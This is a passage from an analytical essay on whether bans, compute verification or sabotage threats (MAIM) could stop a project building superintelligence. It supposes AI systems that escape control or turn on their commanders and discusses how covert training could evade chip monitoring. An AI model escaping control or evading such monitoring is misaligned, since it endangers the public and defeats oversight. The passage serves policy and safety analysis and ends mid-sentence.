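McGinnis's point about defence has held up well, as the Pentagon's 2026 strategy shows. His idea that AI could be built in a garage has not, at least for the most advanced systems. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the computing power used to train the most compute-intensive models has grown about fivefold a year. Developers get it from thousands of specialised chips in very large buildings. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the high-bandwidth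 memory that goes with them, and ASML alone makes the lithography machines. Watching a handful of factories would be much easier for inspectors than the job McGinnis imagined.

He may still be right about the many routes. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants a ban, has published a draft treaty built around chips in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The paper concedes that the treaty would not survive if another approach to AI succeeded with far less computing power.

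They also agree with McGinnis about one country stopping alone. They estimate that the nearest Chinese company might catch up about six months into an American pause. If the United States and China both stopped but did not enforce the ban elsewhere, the next country would probably reach the same point in a couple of years. So the disagreement is about whether a global ban can work, which depends on what the ban is meant to achieve.

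McGinnis judged prohibition by whether it would stop every project permanently, so a single hidden data centre would count as failure. But a ban could also be worth having if it made the violator's project smaller and delayed it. Governments keep tax law because it stops most fraud, even though it doesn't stop all of it. The comparison is imperfect because one superintelligence might bring down everything, which no tax cheat could do. The value of a ban that only delays a project therefore depends on what other people do with the extra time.

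### From chip registration to penalties

Under MIRI's draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence, for decades if necessary. Nobody would be allowed to train a model using more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Developers would need approval for training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, and inspectors would monitor those runs. Smaller runs would be unrestricted.

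These limits are strict enough to rule out training models that anyone can already download. DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues set the limit low because nobody knows what scale of training is dangerous. They chose an even lower limit of 10²³ operations for further training of existing models, because a violator could start from a downloaded model and improve it.

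The coalition would enforce all this mainly through chips:

- Intelligence services and police find the existing chips, using sales records, electricity use, whistleblowers and surprise inspections.
- Inspectors follow new chips from the factory so that none go astray.
- Owners move any large group of chips into a monitored facility. "Large" means more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025.
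- Inspectors in the facility check whether the chips are running an existing model or training a new one. At first they need constant physical access. Tamper-resistant devices on the chips could later do part of the work.

MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) tightens the registration rule to count chip memory as well as speed, which makes it harder to spread secret training over many small sites.

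The drafters would also restrict research, because better algorithms let a smaller training run achieve the same results as a larger one. They think this is feasible partly because few people, probably thousands or tens of thousands, have the necessary skills. Inspectors would interview researchers, protect whistleblowers, and check that monitored training runs use only approved methods. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 possible ways to verify such restrictions, including some for finding covert projects.

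The unpredictability of discoveries, which McGinnis noted, is a problem for this part of the treaty. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing power needed for a given result by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to about two years of ordinary progress. Its inventors were working on machine translation, so a censor looking for superintelligence research in 2017 might well have let their paper through.

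Penalties begin with diplomacy and sanctions and can escalate to disrupting a project directly. States outside the treaty would face export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment.

The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters led by Daniel Kokotajlo, would rather control AI progress than halt it. In its scenario *AI 2040*, published in July 2026 and also called Plan A, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to *Introducing Plan A*, a post by a contributor to the scenario on the blog Astral Codex Ten, both countries move nearly all their chips into data centres that the other can audit. They then raise a shared limit on AI capability until the mid-2030s, when AI roughly matches the most gifted humans, and pause there to work on alignment. The forecasters think China might agree because it shares some of America's fears and, since it is losing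 the race, would benefit from an enforced tie.

Neither plan would do much about AI that a state already has. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, expects severe political obstacles to detailed rules for mobile AI devices in areas such as weapons. The turned weapon could therefore appear in a state that obeyed every limit on training but gave an existing model control of its drones.

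### What inspectors could miss

Koopmanschap and Barten divide verification into three jobs: monitoring the chips inspectors know about, tracking new ones from the factory, and finding the ones a state has hidden. They think inspectors could do the first two even if the limits became much tighter, in the worst case by switching off a facility or stopping a factory. Hidden chips are the weak point, because inspectors can't switch off a facility they haven't found.

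A data centre with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks unusual for a building of its size. In a small test, an automatic classifier using satellite images detected every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed every one below. A data centre with 1,000 chips has cooling equipment like that of a hospital or supermarket. A hundred chips fit in a 12-metre container with nothing distinctive on the outside.

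All of that assumes the owner is not trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out that a state trying to conceal a site could hide 10,000 to 100,000 H100s there, though they think the upper end would be difficult. Scher and Thiergart (2025) write in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that 100,000 H100s need about 130 megawatts, and that some aircraft carriers have reactors of about that size. A state with a nuclear navy would not have to take the power from the public grid.

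Counting chips gives another check. The research group Epoch AI has used public sources to trace the owners of 15.7 million of the world's approximately 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for. But knowing who owns a chip does not always reveal which building houses it. Epoch's catalogue of large data centres, which gives locations, covers only 15 per cent of the chips. Intelligence agencies can presumably do better, but nobody outside them knows by how much.

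A violator could also divide training among many small sites. Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, say that as this kind of training improves, hidden clusters become harder to find by inspection. Whistleblower programmes and records of who has held each chip could still work, since more sites require more chips and more technicians who might talk.

Auditors might also miss some cheating in declared data centres. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log what they use their chips for, so that auditors can see how much computing power goes into making AI more capable. With extra safeguards, they think auditors could keep the error to about 6 per cent even if companies tried hard to cheat. In a country with millions of declared chips, 6 per cent could be more computing power than a secret bunker would hold.

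More intrusive checks would help, but they can give away secrets. A contributor to War on the Rocks argues that each extra assurance in AI verification may expose something of strategic value, while measures to limit the exposure bring back some of the uncertainty. Domestic opponents of the treaty can then use that uncertainty to demand still more checks. A state with nothing to hide about its AI might therefore refuse an inspection to protect other secrets.

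### A limit that loses force every year

A fixed limit on computing power weakens as developers find more efficient algorithms. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts 179 models and 38 tests on a single scale, which allows comparison of models from different years that were never given the same test. Using this scale, the paper estimates that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year, so a developer needs only a sixth as much computing power to reach the same capability a year later. Scher and colleagues use a lower figure of threefold a year, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two to six.

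If a limit stays at 10²⁴ operations and efficiency grows by a factor *g* each year, after *t* years a legal run can do what once took 10²⁴ × *g*ᵗ operations. The table shows how many hidden chips a violator would need to match a run that took 10²⁶ operations when the ban began. I assume that the violator has a year to finish and that each H100 works at half its top speed of about 10¹⁵ operations a second.

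| Years since the ban began | What a legal 10²⁴ run can match, at sixfold a year | Hidden H100s needed, at sixfold a year | Hidden H100s needed, at threefold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ | 6,400 | 6,400 |
| 1 | 6 × 10²⁴ | 1,070 | 2,100 |
| 2 | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | 180 | 710 |
| 3 | 2.2 × 10²⁶ | 30 | 240 |
| 4 | 1.3 × 10²⁷ | 5 | 80 |

At sixfold a year, a legal run would match the old 10²⁶ run in just over two and a half years, and at threefold in a little over four. To hold capability where it was, the coalition would have to keep lowering the limit. At the faster rate, the 10²⁴ limit would have to fall below the 10²² monitoring threshold in the same two and a half years, and by the fourth year a run over the limit could fit in McGinnis's garage.

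The table uses 10²⁶ because Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ operations to train (Kaplan 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Outsiders had usually guessed higher. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposed treaties, four of which set a strict limit on training. MIRI's limit is 10²⁴, another is 10²⁵ and two are 10²⁷. A limit of 10²⁷ would still have allowed Anthropic to train most of its 2026 models, although both proposals with that limit would require a licence from 10²⁵ upwards.

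backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, called the news really bad for agreements that depend on tracking computing power. Another user replied that Kaplan's statement covers most of the models and leaves room for the strongest to have used more. This is a fair correction, but it does not remove the problem. With 10,000 H100s, which a determined state might hide, a project could complete 10²⁶ operations in about eight months.

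The table is not a forecast, for several reasons. Besides the chips to train a final model, a hidden project would need more for experiments and for running the AI afterwards. It would also need people who know how to do what Anthropic did. The sixfold estimate covers years when thousands of researchers were free to experiment and publish, so a ban on research ought to slow the decline. Finally, a model that matched the Claude of 2026 would not be a superintelligence.

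However, a violator that wants to catch up with a known model might improve faster than the field as a whole, because it can copy what others have already discovered. *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year* (2025) puts the yearly gain for this kind of catching up at sixtyfold. A commenter objected that the result depends heavily on a few models, such as Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose makers had used a lot of computing power to compensate for inefficient methods that later developers could easily improve on.

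A limit on what models can do, rather than on the computing power used to train them, would not weaken in this way. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that developers agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. They would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor their AI well enough. Kaplan welcomes the idea but lists drawbacks, including that loss does not measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning, the second stage, which teaches it to write code and solve science problems. Nobody could measure the loss of a model that the reckless agency kept secret, either.

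### How long a secret project would need

According to *Introducing Plan A*, the AI Futures Project's forecasters think that the two governments could trace 98.5 per cent of existing chips. They estimate that if China hid the other 1.5 per cent and used them to train the most dangerous military AI it could, it would need "somewhere north of a decade" to reach an intelligence explosion and a decisive strategic advantage.

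A comment under *Additional research for Plan A*, a post by one of the scenario's authors, quotes the estimate behind this. If China started diverting chips a year before the deal and the United States carried out its side competently, the forecasters are 80 per cent confident that China could get between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI computing power without leaving unambiguous evidence. The commenter puts the median at the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s, a number that large because the world would have far more chips by then. The post's author replies that this figure doesn't account for later detection.

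With that many chips, a project could perform 10²⁶ operations in less than two days, so matching the models of 2026 would not take a decade. The decade must be the time needed to get from there to a superintelligence that can overpower everyone else, with a small share of the world's chips and while the rest of the world's AI improves. That time is much harder to estimate than the number of missing chips, and the forecasters say their intuitions differed and they remain very uncertain. They made the estimate months before Kaplan's disclosure. They also say that covert projects become much more worrying if the deal starts late, when AI is already doing most of the research.

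Even so, suppose the project does have about 1.5 per cent of the world's chips. If an AI's strength were proportional to its computing power, the project's opponents together would be about 66 times as strong. In the crude model of attack and defence, the project would win only if each unit of attack cancelled more than 66 units of defence. A ban that kept the agency to this share would not have stopped it, but would have made its task far harder.

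The advantage disappears if the ban also holds back the defenders. Under MIRI's halt, everyone who obeys keeps roughly the AI they had when it began, and their extra chips cannot make it more capable. Given enough years, a hidden project could overtake all of them with a small fraction of their computing power. McGinnis's warning about the worst states gaining from others' restraint is strongest here, because a cheat stands to gain more the longer everyone else obeys.

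Plan A avoids this by letting the monitored AIs go on improving and by making more computing power available to them. The forecasters reason that algorithms will leak to a covert project but chips will not. The plan also moves everyone closer to dangerous AI. Tom Davidson, an AI researcher, has criticised it for piling up "dry tinder", meaning huge stocks of chips that governments could use in an all-out race as soon as the deal collapsed. MIRI's drafters considered dismantling the chips and the factories, which would be safer because a state that broke out of the treaty might then need a decade or more to rebuild. They decided against it to keep the benefits of existing AI.

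### What earlier bans achieved

The biological weapons treaty that Joy admired is also the best-known example of a ban that a state cheated on. It took effect in 1975 with no inspectors. The Soviet Union, one of its sponsors, then expanded a secret weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments suspected a violation but had little idea of its scale until a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme in 1992.

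A determined state therefore hid a very large project from its rivals for well over a decade, about as long as Plan A's covert project would need. The treaty had no inspections, so the Soviet programme shows little about how well they work. It does show how easily a weapons programme can be disguised when its laboratories are hard to tell from vaccine plants. A data centre with 100,000 chips is much easier to recognise, but a container with a hundred is not. As the computing power needed for dangerous AI falls, detecting it becomes more like detecting biological weapons and less like detecting nuclear ones.

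Nuclear arms control did have inspectors, and its results are better than McGinnis's summary suggests. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine have them today. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them, and countries such as Sweden and South Korea gave up their programmes before they had any. But India, Israel and Pakistan never signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Iraq signed it but ran a secret programme, which inspectors discovered only after the 1991 Gulf War. The discovery led to stricter inspections. Inspectors found evidence of undeclared plutonium in North Korea in 1992. The country left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later.

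North Korea's case shows that a violator can be caught without being stopped. Koopmanschap and Barten do not discuss what should happen after a violation is detected. MIRI's draft does set out penalties, but these might not work against a nuclear power even if inspectors can find its chips.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did not stop every state from getting nuclear weapons, but it probably reduced the number that did and delayed them. The world could live with this partial success because a tenth or eleventh nuclear power cannot defeat all the others. If one hidden AI project could defeat everyone else, stopping nine projects out of ten would not be enough, and a ban would have to delay every such project until something else made the world safe.

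States have also given up weapons that would have worked. In 1995 they agreed to ban lasers designed to blind soldiers permanently, before any army had used them widely in battle. The United States renounced biological weapons in 1969, partly because cheap weapons of mass destruction would help weak countries more than a nuclear superpower. Neither kind of weapon added much to what these states already had. Advanced AI is different because a government may expect it to add more military power than all its other weapons, and because the same models earn money for its companies.

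Treaties can fail without secret cheating. *Introducing Plan A* notes that the nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. The last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals expired in 2026. To last for decades, a ban on superintelligence would have to survive many changes of government in both Washington and Beijing.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Scher and colleagues say that the political will for their treaty does not exist, but the United States and China have begun to talk about AI. Axios reported that after a summit in September 2026, Washington announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for handling AI incidents. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed the subject again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, Catherine Thorbecke wrote in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026),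 while the Chinese account said that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no such agreement in any written statement from the talks.

An incident channel could help if an AI escaped and its own government wanted to warn others. A promise of human control, if both states kept it, would make a weapon less likely to turn against its own side. Nothing reported from either summit would limit AI training, count chips or allow inspections of data centres.

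## Whether rivals could stop it by threat or sabotage

Even if no treaty limits AI training, a state that fears a rival's project can threaten or attack it. Hendrycks and colleagues expect great powers to do this anyway, and think the threat could keep the peace if states handled it well. They call the arrangement mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

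MAIM depends on a state detecting that a rival is trying to gain dominance through AI, judging the result unacceptable, and having the means to disable the project by cyberattack or by strikes on data centres and power plants. It also depends on the rival knowing this and giving up the attempt. If the rival continues, the state starts with small, covert sabotage, then moves up to open cyberattacks, bombing and finally attacks on targets unrelated to AI.

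Nuclear deterrence threatens punishment after an attack. A country with missiles hidden in submarines can absorb an attack and retaliate, so it does not have to catch the attacker in time. Under MAIM, a state has to find a rival's AI project and stop it before it succeeds, because afterwards the state may have nothing left to threaten with. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, accept this difference and compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They add that the saboteur can stay anonymous, since the fear of sabotage deters states no matter who carries it out.

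The two systems also need opposite kinds of engineering, because nuclear deterrence relies partly on weapons that an enemy cannot destroy, while MAIM relies on data centres that rivals can destroy. Delaney argues in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (ASI is artificial superintelligence) that a supporter of MAIM should want data centres to be far from towns and military bases, with security below the highest level so that rivals could see inside. Weaker security would presumably help thieves too, which might spread the most dangerous models more widely.

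Delaney reduces the argument to three claims, with the United States in the lead and China making the threats:

1. China expects to lose nearly all its power if only the United States has superintelligence. (Delaney's credence is about 70 per cent.)
2. If so, China takes action that delays American AI by at least six months. (60 per cent.)
3. If so, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war. (60 per cent.)

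Multiplying these three probabilities gives about 25 per cent. The figures are one person's judgement, but even if each were 80 per cent, the product would be only 51 per cent.

### Seeing the project in time

Intelligence services are already inclined to spy on foreign AI projects. The largest data centres are hard to hide because they are huge and give off a lot of heat. Hendrycks and Khoja also describe security at most AI companies as remarkably lax.

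However, satellite images don't show what the chips are doing. AIs that automate research can run on the same machines as AIs that answer customers' questions, and a better algorithm doesn't change the building. David Abecassis argues in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) that even developers cannot predict how good their next model will be at a given task, such as finding software vulnerabilities. Further work after training can also make a model considerably more capable. A foreign government has to make the same predictions from what its spies bring back. Outsiders overestimated how much computing power Anthropic used for its 2026 models, which suggests that such guesses can be far off.

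Hendrycks and colleagues hope that the threat of sabotage will give states the leverage to demand inspections. Abecassis calls this circular, because a state can make a credible threat only over something it can monitor, and it cannot monitor much AI development until it has the inspections. It could instead threaten something unrelated to dangerous AI, but he expects states to resist that sort of blackmail.

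Poor visibility can also cause needless attacks. Jason Ross Arnold, in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), argues that reliable observation is harder than the MAIM proposal suggests. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, warn that a state might misjudge its rival's progress and strike too early. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that any race to superintelligence brings these dangers, with or without MAIM. Their reply answers the charge that MAIM creates the dangers, but observing a rival's project remains just as difficult.

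How long rivals have to respond depends on how fast AI improves once it does its own research. Abecassis worries that this could happen too quickly for anyone to respond, while Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections have it taking months to years. Delaney points out that slow progress would also be a problem for MAIM, because the United States would never get a decisive advantage and China would have nothing to prevent. MAIM therefore requires progress fast enough to make such an advantage possible but slow enough that China isn't caught unprepared.

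### Agreeing on what is intolerable

Hendrycks proposes a red line at fully automated AI research, in which thousands of AIs design their successors. Developers will probably approach that point gradually, as models take over one research task after another. Abecassis and Delaney both expect "salami slicing", in which a state advances by steps too small to justify an attack.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a threat can deter even if the line that triggers it is vague. American generals have indicated that a destructive enough cyberattack on US infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have not said exactly how destructive, and no rival has tested the threshold by taking down the power grid. Delaney's example is that Russia would probably be bolder about flying aircraft near NATO territory if nobody ever shot at them. Mild sabotage could also show a rival where the line is before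 anything worse happens.

These examples involve acts that both sides recognise as hostile. A company that gives its coding model more of its research may not think it is threatening anyone, and its government may agree. For deterrence to work, the two sides would have to agree on whether AI development can be a threat, as well as on which acts cross the line.

Rivals may not stop the project. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by Burdette and Demelash, studies when a state might attack to prevent a shift in power. It finds, as quoted in Clark's *Import AI 430* (2025), that an attack is most likely if leaders believe AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting benefit from being first. A government that expects to catch up by copying or stealing its rival's models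 has much less reason to risk an attack, and might change its mind only when the project was nearly finished. Clark sees a trap for people who advise governments, because leaders who come to understand how powerful AI could be may also become more willing to attack.

Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at advanced chipmaking or the concentration of computing power in data centres. Spies could watch for these more easily, and states would have time to act. But an early line would give up some of AI's benefits, and it would turn MAIM into something close to a ban enforced by bombing rather than inspections.

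### What sabotage can destroy

Delaney lists possible attacks in order of severity:

- cyberattacks on training runs and data centres
- anonymous sabotage, such as paying local criminals to cut fibre-optic cables
- repeated assassinations of leading researchers
- conventional missile strikes on data centres and the power grid
- small nuclear strikes on the same targets
- nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere, whose electromagnetic pulse would wreck electronics across much of the country

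Milder attacks would probably delay the project without ending it. Developers watch a model's performance closely during training, so Abecassis expects them to notice interference and go back to an earlier saved copy. He notes that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached. An AI project might use several kinds of chip run by different organisations, and operators who saw an attack spreading could cut the power.

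A finished model is harder still to destroy, because it is a file that can be copied. If it has a trillion parameters (the numbers set during training) and each takes one byte, a copy fits on a one-terabyte hard drive. Bombing the data centre would not destroy copies kept elsewhere or erase what the engineers had learned.

Chips are a better target because nobody can copy them. Hendrycks and Khoja think powerful states could block the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years. They also expect protection against sabotage to take so much time and effort that the builder would fall behind. Delaney suggests that a rival might only claim to have planted a hidden flaw in a model, to make its owners afraid to use it for anything military. This would work best against careful owners, so the reckless agency might go ahead anyway.

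Abecassis has seen the United States and China sabotage each other in several war games about AI. This slowed both projects but stopped neither, though he admits the sample is small. As with a ban, the value of the delay depends on how others use it. Delaney estimates that the electromagnetic pulse would set AI back by years, but it would also be a nuclear attack.

### A threat that costs no more than giving up

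Even effective sabotage may not deter a state from pursuing its AI project. Rehman and colleagues observe that the state loses the project whether it stops voluntarily or its rivals destroy it. It may therefore as well continue and hope the project survives.

A little algebra shows how much more the threat needs. Suppose success is worth *V* to the state, giving up is worth 0, and sabotage ends the project with probability *q*. Let *L* be any further loss that comes with the sabotage, such as damage to the rest of the economy. Leaving aside the money spent on the project, the state should give up only if

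*qL* ≥ (1 − *q*)*V*.

If the further loss, *L*, is zero, the state should continue unless sabotage is certain to work. To make it stop, *L* has to be at least a quarter of the prize if sabotage works 80 per cent of the time, and at least the whole prize if sabotage works half the time. When the prize is world dominance, a loss that large probably means war.

Strategists distinguish deterrence by denial, which makes an action likely to fail, from deterrence by punishment, which threatens retaliation even if the action succeeds. Abecassis thinks sabotage cannot stop a rival's AI project reliably enough for denial to work, so MAIM would have to rely on punishment, which is more likely to lead to escalation.

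Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat is useful even against a rival that will not stop. The rival has to spend resources on protection, and may choose safer methods if only the riskiest ones invite an attack. If it refuses inspections and fortifies its data centres, other states learn what it intends and can justify stronger measures. They also doubt that any state would carry on at all costs. Abecassis acknowledges that leaders often avoid gambles with good odds, but adds that fear of subjugation could make them reckless.

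### Attacking a nuclear-armed state

The comparison with Iran's nuclear programme does not hold for retaliation, because Iran had no nuclear weapons when the United States bombed the programme in 2025. During a war in March 2026, Iran bombed Amazon's data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, two countries that also have no nuclear weapons. China, Russia and the United States all have them, and Delaney notes that nuclear-armed rivals have so far avoided major direct conflict with one another.

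The targeted state could also threaten severe retaliation for any strike on its data centres, and rivals would have to take that threat seriously. Much of the state's economy and armed forces may depend on the same machines, so an attack meant only to slow AI research could look like the start of a general war.

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a state seeking total dominance is the aggressor and that sabotaging it is self-defence. They reject Rehman and colleagues' view that the threat is "unilateral and coercive". Whoever is right, the sabotaged state will probably consider the attack unjustified.

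*Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, the revised version of Burdette and Demelash's paper, finds that war is unlikely in absolute terms, but that states are more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. This makes force a less promising way to stop the reckless agency. The nine careful developers' governments may well hold back while the agency is working, and if it succeeds, its state will have more reason to attack them than they had to attack it.

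Burdette and Demelash would rather make such attacks pointless. If AGI depends on very large data centres, they want states to make those centres "dispersed, hardened, and redundant" (quoted in Clark). That would reduce the temptation to strike first, but it would also protect the agency's project and remove the vulnerability that MAIM depends on.

### Leaders who think their AI is safe

Threats work best against a state building an AI that would obey its rulers. Rulers who want to dominate others know what they are attempting and can weigh the possible gain against the chance of losing it. They might decide to wait, but they might also move the work underground or cut testing short to finish before anyone attacks.

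The danger from an escaped AI comes from a mistake. A government that thinks its system is safe and has no plans for conquest does not see itself as making a bid for dominance. If a rival warns that the system could escape, officials may suspect a trick to slow them down. Drawing a red line around an activity, such as fully automated research, would help somewhat, because the government could see that the activity invites sabotage even if it thought the rival's fear was foolish.

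Sabotage, unlike a threat, can work whatever the victim believes. A missile strike that destroyed the chips would stop a careless developer or a hostile one, provided the AI had not already copied itself elsewhere. A cyberattack could backfire, because tampering with a training run might leave a careless developer with a working model that behaves even less predictably.

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which states deter rivals' AI projects by threatening to sabotage them, offers the least protection against a weapon that turns on its commanders. A state could create such a weapon by putting an existing model in charge of its drones, without crossing any red line around research. By the time the weapon turned, there might be no training run left to attack. Rivals would have to fight an ordinary war to disable the drones and networks themselves.

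### Reassurance in place of threats

A leading state could try to remove the fear that makes others want to attack. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask how the United States could prove that it would not "trample" other countries, meaning use powerful AI to threaten their survival. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, also prefers assurance, resilience and mutual restraint to threats of preventive war.

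Promises are easy to make, and Patell and Guest identify two reasons why a rival might disbelieve even one that carries a heavy penalty for breaking it. A penalty that would hurt today may be trivial to a country that AI has made vastly richer and stronger. And the leaders who made the promise may leave office or change their minds once dominance is within reach.

In one of their models, a rival accepts that the leading state means well now but sees a probability *p* that it will turn aggressive later. War today would do the rival harm *c*, and later aggression would do it harm *V*. The rival holds back only if *p* ≤ *c*/*V*. If later aggression would be five times as harmful as war today, the rival attacks when *p* exceeds 20 per cent.

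Spending money to show good intentions does not help much. An aggressive state gains even more than a peaceful one from avoiding an attack while it is vulnerable, so it will spend the same amount and wait. Patell and Guest see more promise in a deposit that the state gets back only if it keeps its word, but the deposit has to be worth at least what the state would gain by trampling its rivals. One version would place American AI chips in a country that Washington has little control over. Americans could use the chips remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its promise.

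Other measures would make it harder for one country to subdue others with AI. Developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how their AIs should behave, and Congress could gain more control over first strikes. In the long run, engineers might build weapons that fire only after an enemy attack, or a switch that cuts power to military data centres if their owner strikes first. Rivals would have to verify these measures and make sure that no unrestricted AI existed elsewhere. The US government is not currently moving in this direction. The Pentagon's demand for "any lawful use" of the models it buys would be hard to reconcile with an AI that refuses to help subdue another country.

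Patell and Guest concede that reassurance is very difficult if a rival is certain that the United States will gain overwhelming power and wants to use it. They think real governments will be less sure. Suppose a rival sees a 50 per cent chance that such an advantage is possible, a 50 per cent chance that the United States would get it, and a 60 per cent chance that it would then trample others. The overall risk is 15 per cent, which is below the 20 per cent threshold in the example above. If the rival were certain of the first two, the risk would be 60 per cent, and reassurance would have to cut it by two-thirds to reach the threshold.

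Assurances about how a state will use its AI could make a frightened rival less likely to rush to build its own, which helps if the agency is acting recklessly out of fear. They would not restrain rulers who want conquest, who could give the same assurances in bad faith. Even sincere assurances offer little protection if the state loses control of its AI.

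## How far ahead one project could get

If neither a ban nor the threat of sabotage stops the agency, it still has to get far enough ahead of everyone else. The philosopher Nick Bostrom set a very high bar for this in 2014, defining a decisive strategic advantage as technological and other advantages that are enough "to achieve complete world domination" (quoted in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, 2025).

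*Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”* (Sotala, 2018) adds a lower threshold, a major strategic advantage, which is "sufficient to pose a catastrophic risk to human society" even if others could still defeat whoever holds it. Germany had roughly this advantage in 1941. It could devastate a continent, but it lost to the coalition that formed against it. An AI might get no further than this because it acted too early, with a plan that killed hundreds of millions of people and then failed. Sotala also points out that an AI that turns on its makers may aim only for room to act on its own and to resist stronger AIs, rather than for control of the world.

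The lead needed to clear each bar depends partly on how much easier attack is than defence, while the way AI progress spreads limits how long a lead anyone can get.

### Hanson and Yudkowsky

In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated on a blog how far ahead one AI project could get, and later published the exchange as a book. They called very fast self-improvement "foom".

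Hanson expected AI to arrive much as farming and industry had. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* summarizes this as a process in which many people invent and improve technologies over decades or centuries, and each technology helps with the next, as gears led to steam engines and steam engines to railways. Hanson thought that a capable AI would need a great many separate skills and pieces of knowledge, and that no project would find most of them alone. He expected developers to buy, sell and copy one another's improvements, so a project that kept to itself would fall behind.

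Yudkowsky expected one project to get far ahead of the others. He granted that the economy with the most knowledge doesn't keep extending its lead over other countries, even though knowledge helps produce more knowledge. He explained that discoveries soon cross borders. An AI that rewrote its own code could use each improvement directly to make the next one, without any of them reaching other projects.

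So far Hanson has been closer to right about how far ahead one project can get. Several companies have stayed within months of one another, and they use many of the same published methods. But people still direct much of their research. Yudkowsky's prediction was about what happens once AIs can do that work themselves, so it hasn't been tested yet.

### Kokotajlo's case for a decisive lead

Daniel Kokotajlo, who now leads the AI Futures Project, argued in 2019 that one project might get a decisive lead even if progress is gradual. He started from a forecast that AI will bring something like the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster. During the Industrial Revolution, weapons became obsolete so quickly that a great power with a 30-year lead could probably have conquered everyone else. The best fleets of 1850, for example, were outdated by 1860. The same advantage would take a lead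 of three years if progress is 10 times faster, or about four months if it is 100 times faster.

Kokotajlo argued that such a project only has to keep its discoveries secret to get ahead, even if it invents less than the rest of the world combined. Suppose the rest of the world publishes 90 useful ideas a year, and the leader finds ten and publishes none. The leader then has 100 ideas to work with, while everyone else has 90.

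Critics answered that projects also trade private ideas with each other, so a project that hoards its own loses access to the ideas others would have traded. A project with nothing to sell would also run short of money and machines as the economy around it boomed. Another critic doubted the military comparison, arguing that if the Germany of 1939 had been sent back to 1910, it would have found no one to supply the goods its army depended on. A country with futuristic AI might also depend on imports from the countries it wanted to defeat.

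Kokotajlo later withdrew his main argument, saying it contained a big mistake. He still thought a decisive lead was possible, but now believed it was less likely the more widely progress was spread among projects. One of his replies to critics still matters for a state agency, though. A government doesn't have to sell anything. It can tax a booming economy to fund a project that publishes nothing, so the project's budget grows with everyone else's success.

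### When growth runs away

The dispute depends heavily on how strongly better AI speeds up AI research. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, begins with an equation that economists use for this kind of feedback:

d*A*/d*t* = *kA*ʳ

Here *A* is a measure of AI's ability, d*A*/d*t* is how fast it is rising, and *k* is a constant. If the exponent *r* is 1, *A* grows exponentially, doubling at regular intervals. If *r* is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last. If *r* is above 1, each doubling takes less time, and in theory *A* reaches infinity by a fixed date.

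Recent models often let *A* stand for how efficiently AI uses its chips. When *A* doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. In these models

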